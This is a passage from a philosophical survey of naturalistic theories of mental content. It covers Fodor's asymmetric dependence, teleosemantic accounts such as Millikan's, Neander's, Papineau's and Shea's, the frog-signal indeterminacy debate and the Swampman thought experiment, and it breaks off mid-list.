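In Ann's case, foxes cause D only because they look like dogs in poor light. If dogs stopped causing D, foxes would stop too. But if Ann's night vision improved, foxes would stop causing D and dogs would still cause it. Since foxes causing D depends on dogs causing it, and not the reverse, D means *dog*, and Ann makes a mistake when a fox causes it. The same reasoning applies to the question about Fido, which would not put her into D unless dogs did. Fodor reaches these results without specifying good light or a period of learning.

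Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory still relies on ideal conditions. He interprets it as a claim about possible worlds, though Fodor was reluctant to do so. On this interpretation, there must be a possible world in which only dogs cause D, and it must be more like the actual world than any in which other things cause D and dogs do not. If only combinations of dogs and other causes could produce D, nothing would show that D meant *dog* rather than one of those combinations. Boghossian concludes that the theory also needs a situation in which D has only one kind of cause, a requirement Fodor had criticised in other theories.

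### What explains the dependence?

Fodor needs the link between foxes and D to depend on the link between dogs and D for some reason other than that D means *dog*. In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam presses this point about words. If asked what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", he would want to know what situation the questioner had in mind. It might be one in which the word referred to something else, and then pictures of cats would presumably stop causing people to say "cat" too. But a theory of what reference is cannot use a difference in reference to explain the dependence.

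Putnam also doubts that the dependence always runs one way. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If pretenders did not, it would probably be because the word meant something else, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor could reply that people might instead be able to recognise every impostor, but a world where they could would be very unlike ours.

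We can explain Ann's case without mentioning meaning, by saying that foxes at dusk look like dogs. But this explanation brings back the distance problem. If doglike images stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing it too. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing D, but doglike images would still cause it. So the link between dogs and D depends on the link between images and D, not the other way round, which means that by Fodor's own test, D means the image.

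Fodor replied that there is no single image. Almost any glimpse, sound or smell can make someone think of a dog if they have suitable background beliefs, so the list of such stimulations is endless, and he denied that a basic symbol could mean an endless list. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge his reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem that the reply creates. Clause 2 requires the links between these stimulations and D to depend on the link between dogs and D. They do not, because the old images and sounds could still cause D if dogs came to look and sound different. The reply may therefore prevent D from meaning an image only by leaving it with no meaning.

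Electrodes raise a similar problem. D is a physical event in Ann's brain, and an electrode could presumably produce it whether or not dogs did. Fodor could exclude such causes as not psychological, but he would have to explain, without using mental terms, which causes are psychological. It is also unclear why anything should be able to trigger a chemical event in Ann's brain only because dogs can. The natural answer is that Ann associates the event with dogs, but if "associates" means that D represents dogs to her, the answer assumes what the theory was meant to explain. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* adds that some dependences of the right form have nothing to do with meaning, so finding one would not establish what D represents.

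Putnam also argues that words with definitions pose a problem for Fodor's theory. Suppose someone coins "superbillionaire" for anyone worth at least a hundred billion dollars, and the few people who qualify keep their wealth secret. These people may never cause anyone to say the word, but it still refers to them. Fodor could limit his theory to words without definitions, but Putnam answers that nobody can tell which words those are without already interpreting the language. This objection has less force against a theory of basic mental symbols, since a symbol such as D might lack a definition even if nobody could establish that it did.

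### Twins and replicas

Philosophers usually classify causal theories as externalist, and a theory that appeals to past causes clearly is. But a theory based on laws and dispositions doesn't need to appeal to the past. Aydede argues that, for this reason, Fodor's theory does not give physical twins different contents.

Aydede sets a version of the Twin Earth case in a forest where two communities live before modern chemistry. One has only H2O and the other only XYZ, which he supposes to be physically possible, and nobody can travel between them. Smith lives in one community and his molecule-for-molecule twin in the other, and each would respond to either liquid with the inner state that goes with the word "water". Anything that stopped one liquid from causing this state would also stop the other, so neither liquid's link to the state is more basic. Aydede concludes that for both men the state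 means *H2O or XYZ*. Fodor had described Dretske as accepting a similar result for someone who lives on a planet with both liquids but learns about water from only one of them.

Fodor wanted to avoid this conclusion. One of his answers was to count only encounters that could really happen, so XYZ does not matter to Smith if it is too far away to reach. Aydede asks what to say if only a taboo keeps Smith from crossing a mountain pass, or if an alien spaceship might carry him across. Any rule that settled such cases would probably be arbitrary.

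Fodor's other answer was that speakers intend to use "water" for a single kind of liquid, so they would stop applying it to XYZ, but not to H2O, if they could tell the two apart. However, an intention already has content, so it cannot explain the content of a basic mental symbol. Aydede adds that people who could tell the liquids apart would have learned some chemistry, which would change their dispositions. But Clause 2 is about the dispositions that Smith and his twin have now.

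The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a different conclusion about jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". If either stopped causing the "jade" thought, the other would stop too, and so would jade in general. By Fodor's clauses, the entry concludes, the thought cannot mean jadeite, nephrite or even jade. A thought can therefore have Aydede's disjunctive content only if the parts of a disjunction do not count as rivals to the whole. On either view, Fodor's theory does not give twins the different contents that Putnam gave them.

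The result supports a version of claim (b), that a thinker's present intrinsic physical properties fix content. A perfect replica of Ann created a moment ago would have all her dispositions, so D would mean *dog* in the replica too, although no dog had ever affected it. Fodor accepted this about Davidson's Swampman, saying that "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". The support is limited because dispositions depend on laws as well as on a thinker's make-up, so two physical duplicates in worlds with different laws might respond to different things. Fodor also allowed that other people, such as tree experts, help sustain the link between some thoughts and their objects, so for *elm* and *beech* he needed facts outside the thinker.

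D can mean *dog* in the new replica only if the theory does not require dogs to have actually caused D at some time. Even clause 3, read strictly, excludes a replica that nothing has yet affected. Artiga (2012) finds the same tension in Jesse Prinz's theory, which says that a concept refers to things that both lawfully covary with it and first caused it. Prinz included the covariation so that Swampman could have thoughts, but the first-cause requirement rules them out.

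Aydede suggests that there may be more than one legitimate kind of content. He illustrates this with Dretske's example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from oxygen that would harm them. If someone moved these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets would guide them up towards the oxygen. If we consider what the magnets would do anywhere, they carry information about magnetic north. If we consider only the northern hemisphere, we can say that they carry information about oxygen-free water. Similarly, Smith's state carries information about *H2O or XYZ* if we consider every physically possible environment, and about H2O if we consider only local ones.

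Aydede thinks the unrestricted kind of content is more useful for psychology and the restricted kind for explaining how creatures navigate the world they live in. He accepts that interests guide the choice between them, but denies that this makes information subjective. Once someone has specified the environments, what the state covaries with in them is an objective matter. But that does not settle which environments determine what Smith is thinking about.

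If only present surroundings count, Oscar's thoughts change as soon as he wakes up on Twin Earth, which Burge thought unlikely. If the surroundings in which a thinker acquired the thought count instead, a replica that had just come into existence would have no such surroundings.

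## Biological function as the source of content

Causal theories that rely on normal conditions need a natural substitute for the purposes people give thermometers. Biology seems to offer one. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, and a heart that cannot pump is defective even if it still thumps. If a brain state can have a function in the same sense, it can fail to perform that function, and a false thought may be a failure of this kind. Theories that ground content in functions are called teleosemantics.

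### What makes something a function

In the 1970s Larry Wright suggested that to call Z the function of X is to say at least that X is there because it does Z. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they make a thumping sound. But a diseased heart that cannot pump can hardly be there because it pumps. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, finds a further difficulty in Wright's "because". Wright denied that his formula was short for a claim about what things like X had done in the past. What a heart does today would then have to explain why it exists today, and Wright does not say how it could.

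Millikan's explanation is historical. Very roughly, an item has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends a similar account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Functions defined by this kind of causal history are called etiological. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestors' pumping helps explain why it is there. Several theorists count only recent selection, because a trait can lose a function over time. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from wings that selection favoured for flight.

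A thing's function need not be what it usually does, either. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function.

The main rival account comes from Robert Cummins, who identifies a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan replies that this gives clouds the function of producing rain, because of their place in the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose. Cummins's account also implies that a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Some of his supporters answer that biologists can do without the idea of malfunction, or that a malfunction is only a statistically unusual performance. The sperm example is evidence against the statistical answer. A theory of content that explains error as malfunction cannot give up the idea of malfunction.

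Critics of the historical account object that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, as a chemist does in saying that water is H2O, rather than analysing what people have in mind when they speak of functions. Neander defends the account as a conceptual analysis, and thinks it is a mistake to defend it by rejecting such analysis. On either view, saying that a heart is "supposed to" pump reports a fact about its ancestry and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

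### What the frog's signal means

When something small, dark and moving passes in front of a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanisms that control the tongue respond by snapping. Millikan calls the visual system the signal's producer and the tongue mechanisms its consumer. On Papineau's general account of the content of such states, if a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E, then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B will bring about E.

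The recipe avoids the regress that threatened the view that a picture represents something *to someone*. The consumer interprets the signal in a sense, but only by acting on it, so no further thought has to supply the signal's content.

On Millikan's theory, the function of the frog's tongue mechanisms is to provide food, because they spread among frogs by doing so. When a snap fed an ancestor in the usual way, the signal had to correspond to food within reach for the snap to succeed. In a 1991 passage that Martínez quotes in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Millikan concludes, "So the firing means frog food." The signal also varies with time and place, so a signal here and now means that there is food here and now. If a pellet sets it off, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food.

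This result depends on what happened to earlier frogs. Two frogs could match in every intrinsic physical respect, but their signals might mean different things if selection had favoured the same mechanism in their ancestors for different reasons. The theory is therefore incompatible with claim (b), that present intrinsic properties fix content, but compatible with claim (c), since selection is part of the world's physical history.

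Millikan's theory also answers the distance problem of why a state represents an object rather than the light it reflects. Neither light nor a retinal image feeds a frog, so neither explains why snapping succeeded. Dretske required the signal to be reliable, but for Millikan it only has to have been right often enough for frogs to benefit. Papineau illustrates this with monkeys that raise the alarm for eagles. Suppose clouds and aeroplanes cause most of their alarms. The alarm still means *eagle*, because looking up at a cloud brings no benefit, and only the occasions when there was an eagle explain why monkeys respond as they do. A theory on which a state means whatever most often causes it would give the wrong answer here.

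But besides food, the ancestral frogs needed oxygen and normal gravity, which no one thinks the signal represents. Millikan's defenders exclude these because they were present whether or not the signal was. Neander raises an objection that this does not answer. If a fly was infected or a crow was nearby, a snap could end in disease or death. So on Millikan's account the signal should mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*, and so on for every other condition of success.

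Millikan replied that content must also be something the producer has the function of tracking. The light that reaches a frog's eye carries no information about infection, so infection cannot be part of the content. Martínez doubts this, citing male hoverflies, which dart after anything that casts the right sort of shadow. A male cannot distinguish fertile females from infertile ones. But most females are fertile, for lasting biological reasons, so a signal that raises the probability that a female is nearby also raises the probability that a fertile one is. On most definitions of information, that is enough for the signal to carry information about fertile females. Millikan suggested to him that she could accept *fertile* as part of the content without accepting anything further. Martínez thinks the same reasoning also adds *will not be eaten before she breeds*. If he is right, appealing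 to information does not rule out that the frog represents a healthy fly rather than just a fly.

Papineau limits content differently, by distinguishing what a part of an organism is specifically for from the benefits that follow if the other parts also do their jobs. The heart's specific function is to pump. If the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen, the heart has still done what it is for. A desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if the stomach is diseased. If the frog's tongue mechanisms are specifically for getting food into its stomach, then the signal means roughly *food within reach*. The signal's content doesn't include infections and crows, because they do their damage after the frog has swallowed the food.

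This answer depends on how one divides the frog's feeding into jobs. Someone could say that the tongue mechanisms are only for delivering whatever the frog has snapped at to the stomach, and that the gut does the rest. A pellet would then satisfy the signal as well as a fly. Papineau once held that the content of such states is indeterminate in animals without beliefs and desires, but he gave up that view in his 2016 account.

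### Neander's alternative

Neander starts with the system that produces the signal. She observes that a sensory system can have the function of responding to something, which means that the thing causes the system to enter a certain state. Selection favoured the frog's visual system partly because it tended to produce the signal when something small, dark and moving came into view. Selection did not favour the system for responding to food as such, because a fly's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. So in Neander's view, the signal means that there is something small, dark and moving.

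This account needs its own solution to the distance problem, since the frog responds to a fly by responding to light. Neander's condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, has two clauses. A sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer link in the causal chain, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to the nearer link, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

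Responding to a certain pattern of light was useful to frogs as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, not the other way around, so the signal represents the thing and not the light. Clause 1 rules out food as the content because the signal was never a response to nutritional value, even though responding to small, dark, moving things was useful as a means of getting food. Price and Artiga have questioned whether clause 2 fits with Neander's basic idea. Schulte thinks it does, but also thinks the theory assigns the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

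On Neander's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake, because its visual signal represents something small, dark and moving, and the pellet fits that description. The theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. If its visual system produces the same signal in response to a large object, the signal is false.

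Neander defends her answer mainly by arguing that it fits the science of vision. Vision researchers generally hold that a brain represents the surface features of things before it represents deeper ones, such as whether they are edible. Millikan's theory, by contrast, seems to imply that the frog visually represents food without first representing shape or movement. But Neander's theory is hard to extend because it requires a representation to be causally connected to what it represents, and thoughts about tomorrow are not caused by tomorrow. This is not a counterexample, since she offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual states, but the theory leaves most human thought unexplained.

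### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is wrong with theories like Millikan's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that hour. The climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

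Pietroski thinks that B plainly means *red*, and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. On Millikan's theory, B means something like *no snorf here*, since that condition explains why climbing helped, and the kimu do not represent red. Pietroski adds that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it.

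The flag case does not prove much, because a pellet fools a frog in the same way and Millikan already counts that as an error. It is harder to accept that an animal has a perceptual state about predators it could not recognise. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. She suggests that a tortoise can think there is food in a certain direction, although nothing can see that food is nutritious. Carolyn Price also defends the result, because she thinks avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But a wish to see red is also a reason, and it is the one that would explain why the kimu walked up to the flag.

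Neander's theory implies that B means *red*, since the mechanism responds to red. This is the more plausible answer for a state of the visual system. Other representations may work differently, and the tortoise example suggests that animals may represent more than the surfaces of things. But the case shows that the benefit that explains why a response spread can be remote from anything the animal perceives or wants.

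### Could selection tell the difference?

Fodor argued in 1990 that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. Suppose, as Fodor knew was unrealistic, that flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings. Then snapping at flies was always exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the function of the frog's detector as detecting either. If content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us, and the theory has not explained it in naturalistic terms.

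The problem arises even when the match is imperfect. Martínez shows this with probabilities for an imaginary creature that grabs round orange objects, most of which are peaches. To illustrate the reasoning with invented figures, suppose the frog snaps 50 times, at 30 healthy flies, 10 infected flies and 10 drifting seeds. A healthy fly adds 10 units of benefit, an infected fly subtracts 5 and a seed subtracts 1.

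| Described as a detector of | Correct snaps | Benefit from correct snaps | Mistaken snaps | Benefit from mistaken snaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving things | 50 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Flies | 40 | 250 | 10 | −10 | 240 |
| Healthy flies | 30 | 300 | 20 | −60 | 240 |

Each description sorts the same 50 events into successes and mistakes differently, but the total is always 240. Selection depends on the total, so the fact that the detector was worth having does not show which description is right.

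A common reply distinguishes selection *of* things from selection *for* a property. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy in which balls of several sizes drop through holes. Only the smallest reach the bottom, and all of these happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size let them through. Properties that always occur together can therefore differ in what they cause, and perhaps selection was for detecting food rather than small, dark, moving things.

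Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this reply recurrent and unsuccessful. It works well for ruling out a property that made no difference, like the greenness of the balls. But in the frog's case, both properties made a difference. The fly's size and movement set off the signal, and its nutritional value kept the frog alive. If either had been missing, selection would not have favoured the detector.

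Neander described this further problem in 1995 with an example about antelopes. Suppose a change in the shape of their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground with better pasture, so they were healthier and left more offspring. Selection would have favoured the new shape for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and get the nutrients it needed to survive and breed. Selection favoured the detector for this whole series of effects, so a theory of content has to choose a stage in it.

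Millikan's and Neander's theories each give the frog's representation a single content, which is food for Millikan and something small, dark and moving for Neander. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which Neander originally wrote and Schulte revised in 2022, concludes that the theories now at the centre of discussion have ample resources for both problems, though it adds that the success of their solutions is debated. The entry is right that neither theory is indeterminate about the frog in the way Fodor described. But the history of frogs contains both food and small, dark, moving things, so choosing between the theories requires a reason that selection itself does not supply, such as Neander's appeal to the science of vision.

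Some philosophers would rather not choose among the candidate contents of the frog's signal. Nicholas Agar includes everything that mattered, so that the signal means *small, dark, moving frog food*. Artiga objects that by the same reasoning the content should also include not being poisonous and being good for the frog's fitness, and no scientist would describe a signal that way. Dennett sees nothing wrong with indeterminacy here. Bergman argued in 2021 that the indeterminacy is mild, more like the vagueness of an ordinary word than like there being no fact at all, and that there are good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs. His view would also explain why philosophers have argued for so long about what the frog's signal means. I find this persuasive about frogs, but its value for a theory of human thought depends on the claim that beliefs are different.

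### Flies after all

Martínez suggests that the frog's signal means *fly*, rather than picking out just one of the candidate properties. Selection could favour the frog's detector only because a property the frog could detect, such as being small and dark, regularly occurred with a useful one, such as being nutritious. Something had to keep these properties together for long enough, and in this case it was the reproduction of flies. Some philosophers think that many natural kinds are clusters of properties held together by an underlying mechanism. On Martínez's proposal, the content of the signal is the kind that this mechanism sustains.

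More than one mechanism may keep the same properties together. If the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, it would hold together the properties of being small, dark and nutritious, along with many others. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism that sustains the smallest cluster, so that the content of the frog's representation doesn't include unrelated things such as the planet's iron core.

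Artiga objects that patterns of light on the retina also regularly accompany flies, and nothing in the proposal excludes them from the cluster, so Martínez loses the solution to the distance problem that Millikan's theory provided. Artiga also objects that the proposal suits only things that form clusters, while an animal might represent redness, which probably does not form one.

His own theory begins with Millikan's. Considering what explains the consumer's success rules out the light as the content and leaves several properties that help to explain why snapping worked, such as being a fly, being small and being nutritious. The content is whichever of these best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why the thing is small, has wings and is nutritious. Being small does not explain why it is nutritious, and being nutritious does not explain why it has wings. So the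 content is again *fly*. If the first step leaves only one property, as might happen with redness, that property is the content.

Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which he at first supposes eats only mosquitoes. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. None of these explains the presence of the others, so the dragonfly's signal means *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper* and so on. He thinks *bug* is a fair approximation of this. The same would be true of a frog with a varied diet. This content is less tidy than *fly*, but a signal caused by a pellet would still be an error.

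Both proposals give answers that sound right, and Artiga counts this in favour of his. But his theory needs an added assumption, that one explanation is better than another as a matter of fact, whatever anyone's interests are. He acknowledges this and notes that etiological theories of function already rely on explanations of this sort. Putnam argues that our interests determine which cause counts as *the* cause, and his argument, if sound, would also apply to which explanation counts as the best. Artiga also presents his conditions as sufficient only for simple states, and expects beliefs and desires to need something more.

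### States that natural selection never shaped

On Papineau's account of human thought, a desire is for whatever effect selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the belief they act on is that there is food in the fridge. Critics object that someone could want to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. No ancestor of anyone alive had this desire, so evolution cannot have favoured it for its effects. The desire for sunny weather is also a problem, because it has never made the sun come out. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to a few basic desires and beliefs, and thereby to the concepts in them, which people then combine in new ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this reply promising but in need of detail.

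Millikan relies on derived functions. If a mechanism has the function of producing items that do F, then an item it produces for this purpose can have the function of doing F, even if nothing like it has existed before. Suppose a keeper always feeds a frog from a yellow dish, and the frog learns to approach the dish. The frog's ancestors never saw such a dish, but if selection favoured its capacity to learn because learning led earlier frogs to food, the state it acquires by learning has the function of leading it to food. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff defends this approach against Justin Garson and others, who doubt that the traditional theory can give functions to traits that first appear during an animal's life.

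Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory covers the same cases more directly. He calls it varitel semantics because it allows several kinds of relation to fix content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a system that represents things produces certain outcomes, and these must meet three conditions.

- The outcomes are robust, meaning that the system produces them in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
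- Some process has stabilised them.
- The system produces them by means of inner states that stand in a useful relation to the world. The states may correlate with features of the environment, or their relations to one another may mirror relations among things outside, as on a map.

Natural selection is one stabilising process, and learning is another. The frog keeps approaching the yellow dish because doing so has brought it food, and this gives the approach a function that does not depend on how learning evolved. The third process is persistence. A behaviour that has helped keep an animal alive partly explains why the animal is still there to behave in this way, even if it has never bred and has learned nothing from the results. Shea also accepts functions that come from design. Because his theory does not require a separate producer and consumer, it can apply to brains in which everything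 connects with everything else.

Critics think Shea counts too many things as representing. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not count as robust, but one that also closes them when the light changes does, at least minimally. This is a small difference on which to base the distinction between things that represent and things that don't. Shea may also face the problems raised by the infected fly and the crow because, like Millikan and Papineau, he ties content to the conditions under which behaviour succeeds.

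His theory has a clear advantage, though, for states that evolution never shaped. It requires only that the behaviour was beneficial at some earlier time, so the creature needs no ancestors. A creature with no past would have no functions when it first appeared, but it could begin to acquire them by staying alive.

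## Swampman, a duplicate without a history

Millikan, Neander and Papineau hold that the content of a thought depends on the past, largely on what happened to the thinker's ancestors. On their theories, if an exact copy of a thinker lacked this past, it would have no functions and so no thoughts. Davidson described such a copy in 1987, in an address on how people know their own minds.

### Davidson's replica and its forerunners

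Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, which he calls Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denies that Swampman recognises the friends, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place" (quoted in Millikan, *On Swampkinds*, 1996). He also does not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

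Davidson's reason was that Swampman has learned nothing. He took Putnam's cases to show that how someone learned a word affects what the word means. He compared differences in meaning to the difference between being sunburned and not being sunburned. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun damaged one person's skin and a lamp damaged the other's, only the first person is sunburned.

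His verdict is hard to reconcile with another part of his philosophy. Davidson thought a stranger could work out what speakers mean by matching the sentences they accept with what is happening around them. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* explains, following Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, that this stranger would interpret Swampman just as he would interpret Davidson, and would conclude that Swampman recognised its friends. Davidson apparently came to regret inventing the example.

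Christopher Boorse had used a similar case in 1976, against Wright's account of functions. He imagined a population of rabbits that formed by accident, and claimed that their organs would have functions even though the rabbits had no ancestors. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, quotes another of Boorse's examples, in which biologists discover that the lion species came into existence by chance. Boorse thought this would not refute everything they had said about the functions of lions' organs. His examples were about functions, not thoughts, but if functions don't require a history, a theory that grounds content in functions need not require one either.

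In Millikan's 1984 version, randomly moving molecules come together to form an exact double of the reader. She said that the double would have no beliefs, fears or hopes, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. Davidson was concerned with a missing personal history and Millikan mainly with missing ancestors, and either can be missing without the other. A person with normal ancestors might owe all their neural connections to severe electric shocks rather than experience. A replica that had lived among people for ten years would have a personal history but still no ancestors, so Davidson's reason for denying it thoughts would have weakened, but Millikan's would not.

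### What is in dispute

Nearly everyone accepts that Swampman does not remember Davidson's friends, since it has never met them. If it thinks it is going home to its wife, it is wrong, because the house and the wife are Davidson's. If Kripke is right about names, it cannot yet refer to the friends by name, since no chain of use connects it with them. The dispute is about whether it has any thoughts at all, even that the water around its legs is wet.

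Someone who says that Swampman has *false* memories of Davidson's friends has accepted, perhaps without noticing, the disputed claim that Swampman's states have content, because a state that represents nothing cannot be false. On Davidson's view, Swampman has only brain states like those that were memories in Davidson.

*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the replica would not behave like Davidson. Its brain would be adjusted to the place where Davidson was standing, but it would appear in a different part of the swamp. What it saw and felt would clash with what its brain was adjusted to, and it might be permanently insane. But a man thrown a few yards by lightning would presumably recover from a similar clash, and Davidson could have avoided the clash by telling the story about himself asleep in the dark. In any case, claim (b), that a thinker's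 present intrinsic physical properties fix content, requires only that the two match physically at one moment, not that they go on to behave alike in different places.

### Twin-Tercel

Historical theorists can reply that we should not rely on the intuition that Swampman thinks. Neander points out that in nature, anything so intricately organised that it seems made for a purpose comes from a process of design, and she counts natural selection as one such process. People are therefore used to inferring functions from appearances, and may keep doing so in an imaginary case where the inference fails.

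Dretske supported this reply with another example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a molecule-for-molecule replica of his old car, a Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of petrol in its "tank". According to Dretske, nothing justifies calling the gauge broken, though we may be inclined to, because nobody designed it to do anything. He thinks we should perhaps correct our judgment about Swampman's thoughts in the same way.

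Lalor makes a similar point about a man who is having a heart attack when his exact double appears. Something is wrong with the man's heart because it is supposed to pump blood. The double's heart is in the same condition, but it was never supposed to do anything. Lalor sets out the argument that historical theorists draw from such cases:

1. Nothing has content unless norms apply to it.
2. No norms apply to something like Swampman, which belongs to no kind with a history.
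3. Therefore, Swampman's states have no content.

Someone could accept what Dretske says about the car and still reject this argument. A gauge has derived content, so it represents nothing without makers or users, but the disagreement about Swampman concerns original content. The norm that premise 1 requires may be only that a state can be true or false, which is not obviously the same as working or failing to work. If a correct theory gave Swampman's states truth conditions on some other basis, premise 2 would be false.

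By contrast, Fodor argued that science should classify things by what they can cause. Swampman's mental states, whether or not they are beliefs, can cause exactly what Davidson's could, so on his view psychologists should classify them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that by this standard the failed kidneys of people on dialysis would not count as kidneys. Biologists do classify by ancestry, so a historical classification of mental states would not be unscientific, but this doesn't show that psychologists need one.

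### The comparison with water

A bolder reply is that even a firm intuition about Swampman would be irrelevant. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water does not refute them. Theories that ground content in functions are likewise meant to identify what representation is, so on this view imagining Swampman does not refute them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this reply.

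Millikan and Neander hold that the intuition that Swampman would have thoughts is false. If water is H2O, there could not be water without H2O, even though it was natural in 1700 to think there could. Similarly, on their view, Swampman could exist but could not have thoughts.

In 2001 Papineau defended a more cautious version, on which the intuition that Swampman would have beliefs may be true. He took the theory to be about the actual world, where every state that plays the role of a belief also has a history of selection. The theory could therefore be true even if Swampman would have beliefs in some merely possible world.

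The cautious version gives up too much. If a being could have beliefs without any history of selection, such a history is not what makes a state a belief, even if every actual belief has one. Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that anyone who admits this possibility has abandoned the reduction the theory was supposed to provide. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued that the cautious version becomes a different theory, on which "belief" means whatever state plays a certain causal role. Papineau now holds that Swampman definitely would not represent anything.

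Papineau had also conceded that Swampmen would be a real threat if there were many of them in the actual world. Uwe Peters argued in 2014 that many creatures have been enough like Swampman to pose this threat. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state that responds to snakes and makes the animal flee, and the animal survives and passes the state on to its offspring. The state can represent snakes in the offspring because it now has a history of selection, but it represented nothing in the parent, even though the parent responded to snakes in the same way. Every basic kind of representation must have begun with a state like this in an animal like the parent.

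Unlike Swampman, Peters's animal has ancestors and is not an exact duplicate of its offspring. He thinks these differences do not matter, because the new state has no history of its own. But his case is less troubling for historical theories. Few people have firm intuitions about whether a mutant's first response to a snake represents the snake, whereas Swampman seems to hold conversations. Someone who thinks that content emerges gradually can also deny a sharp difference between the parent and its offspring.

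Peters mentions another objection, which Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the state represented nothing in the first animal, representing snakes cannot have helped that animal survive. A historical theorist can accept this. The state helped because it occurred when snakes were near and made the animal flee, and on a historical theory it came to represent snakes because it had helped in this way. But the theorist must then accept that content does not explain why the state first spread.

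### Schulte and Papineau on what a nature explains

Another of Schulte's objections applies to both versions of the water reply. Water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but nobody thinks this is what makes it water. Being H2O is a better candidate because it explains the features by which people recognise water, such as how it flows and when it boils. People recognise beliefs by what causes them and what they cause. A history of selection does not seem to explain these present dispositions, since Swampman has them without the history. The explanation must lie in something that Swampman and Davidson share.

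Schulte did not conclude that historical theories are false. He suggested that the everyday concept of a belief includes a standard that false beliefs fail to meet, and that a history of selection could explain this standard. Papineau doubts this suggestion. Theories without history also distinguish true beliefs from false ones, which is a kind of standard. If the standard is instead about what beliefs are designed to do, opponents of historical theories will deny that the everyday concept includes it.

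In 2022 Papineau answered Schulte with an argument about natural kinds:

1. The members of a natural kind share many properties. Samples of water have the same density and conductivity, and horses have manes and uncloven hooves.
2. Most of these properties do not cause one another. If properties regularly occur together without causing one another, they have a common cause.
3. The nature of a kind is the property that explains why its members share the others.
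4. This property can be historical.
5. Systems that represent things are a natural kind, and they share their other properties because natural selection shaped them to fit behaviour to circumstances.
6. Therefore, being shaped in this way is the nature of representation, and Swampman represents nothing.

For step 4, Papineau borrows a distinction from Millikan. Samples of water are alike because of what they are made of. Copies of *Moby Dick* are alike because people copied them from one original, and he thinks tigers are alike for a similar reason. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large mouths or beaks and an ability to swoop because catching insects in the air favoured these traits in each lineage separately, not because they inherited them from a common ancestor.

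Papineau thinks representation belongs with the last of these examples. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, and he lists five features that systems of representation tend to share:

- One part produces inner states and another responds to them with suitable behaviour.
- There is a range of states for a range of circumstances, such as flies in different directions.
- The same thing can produce the same state by different routes, as when a monkey identifies a leopard from several angles.
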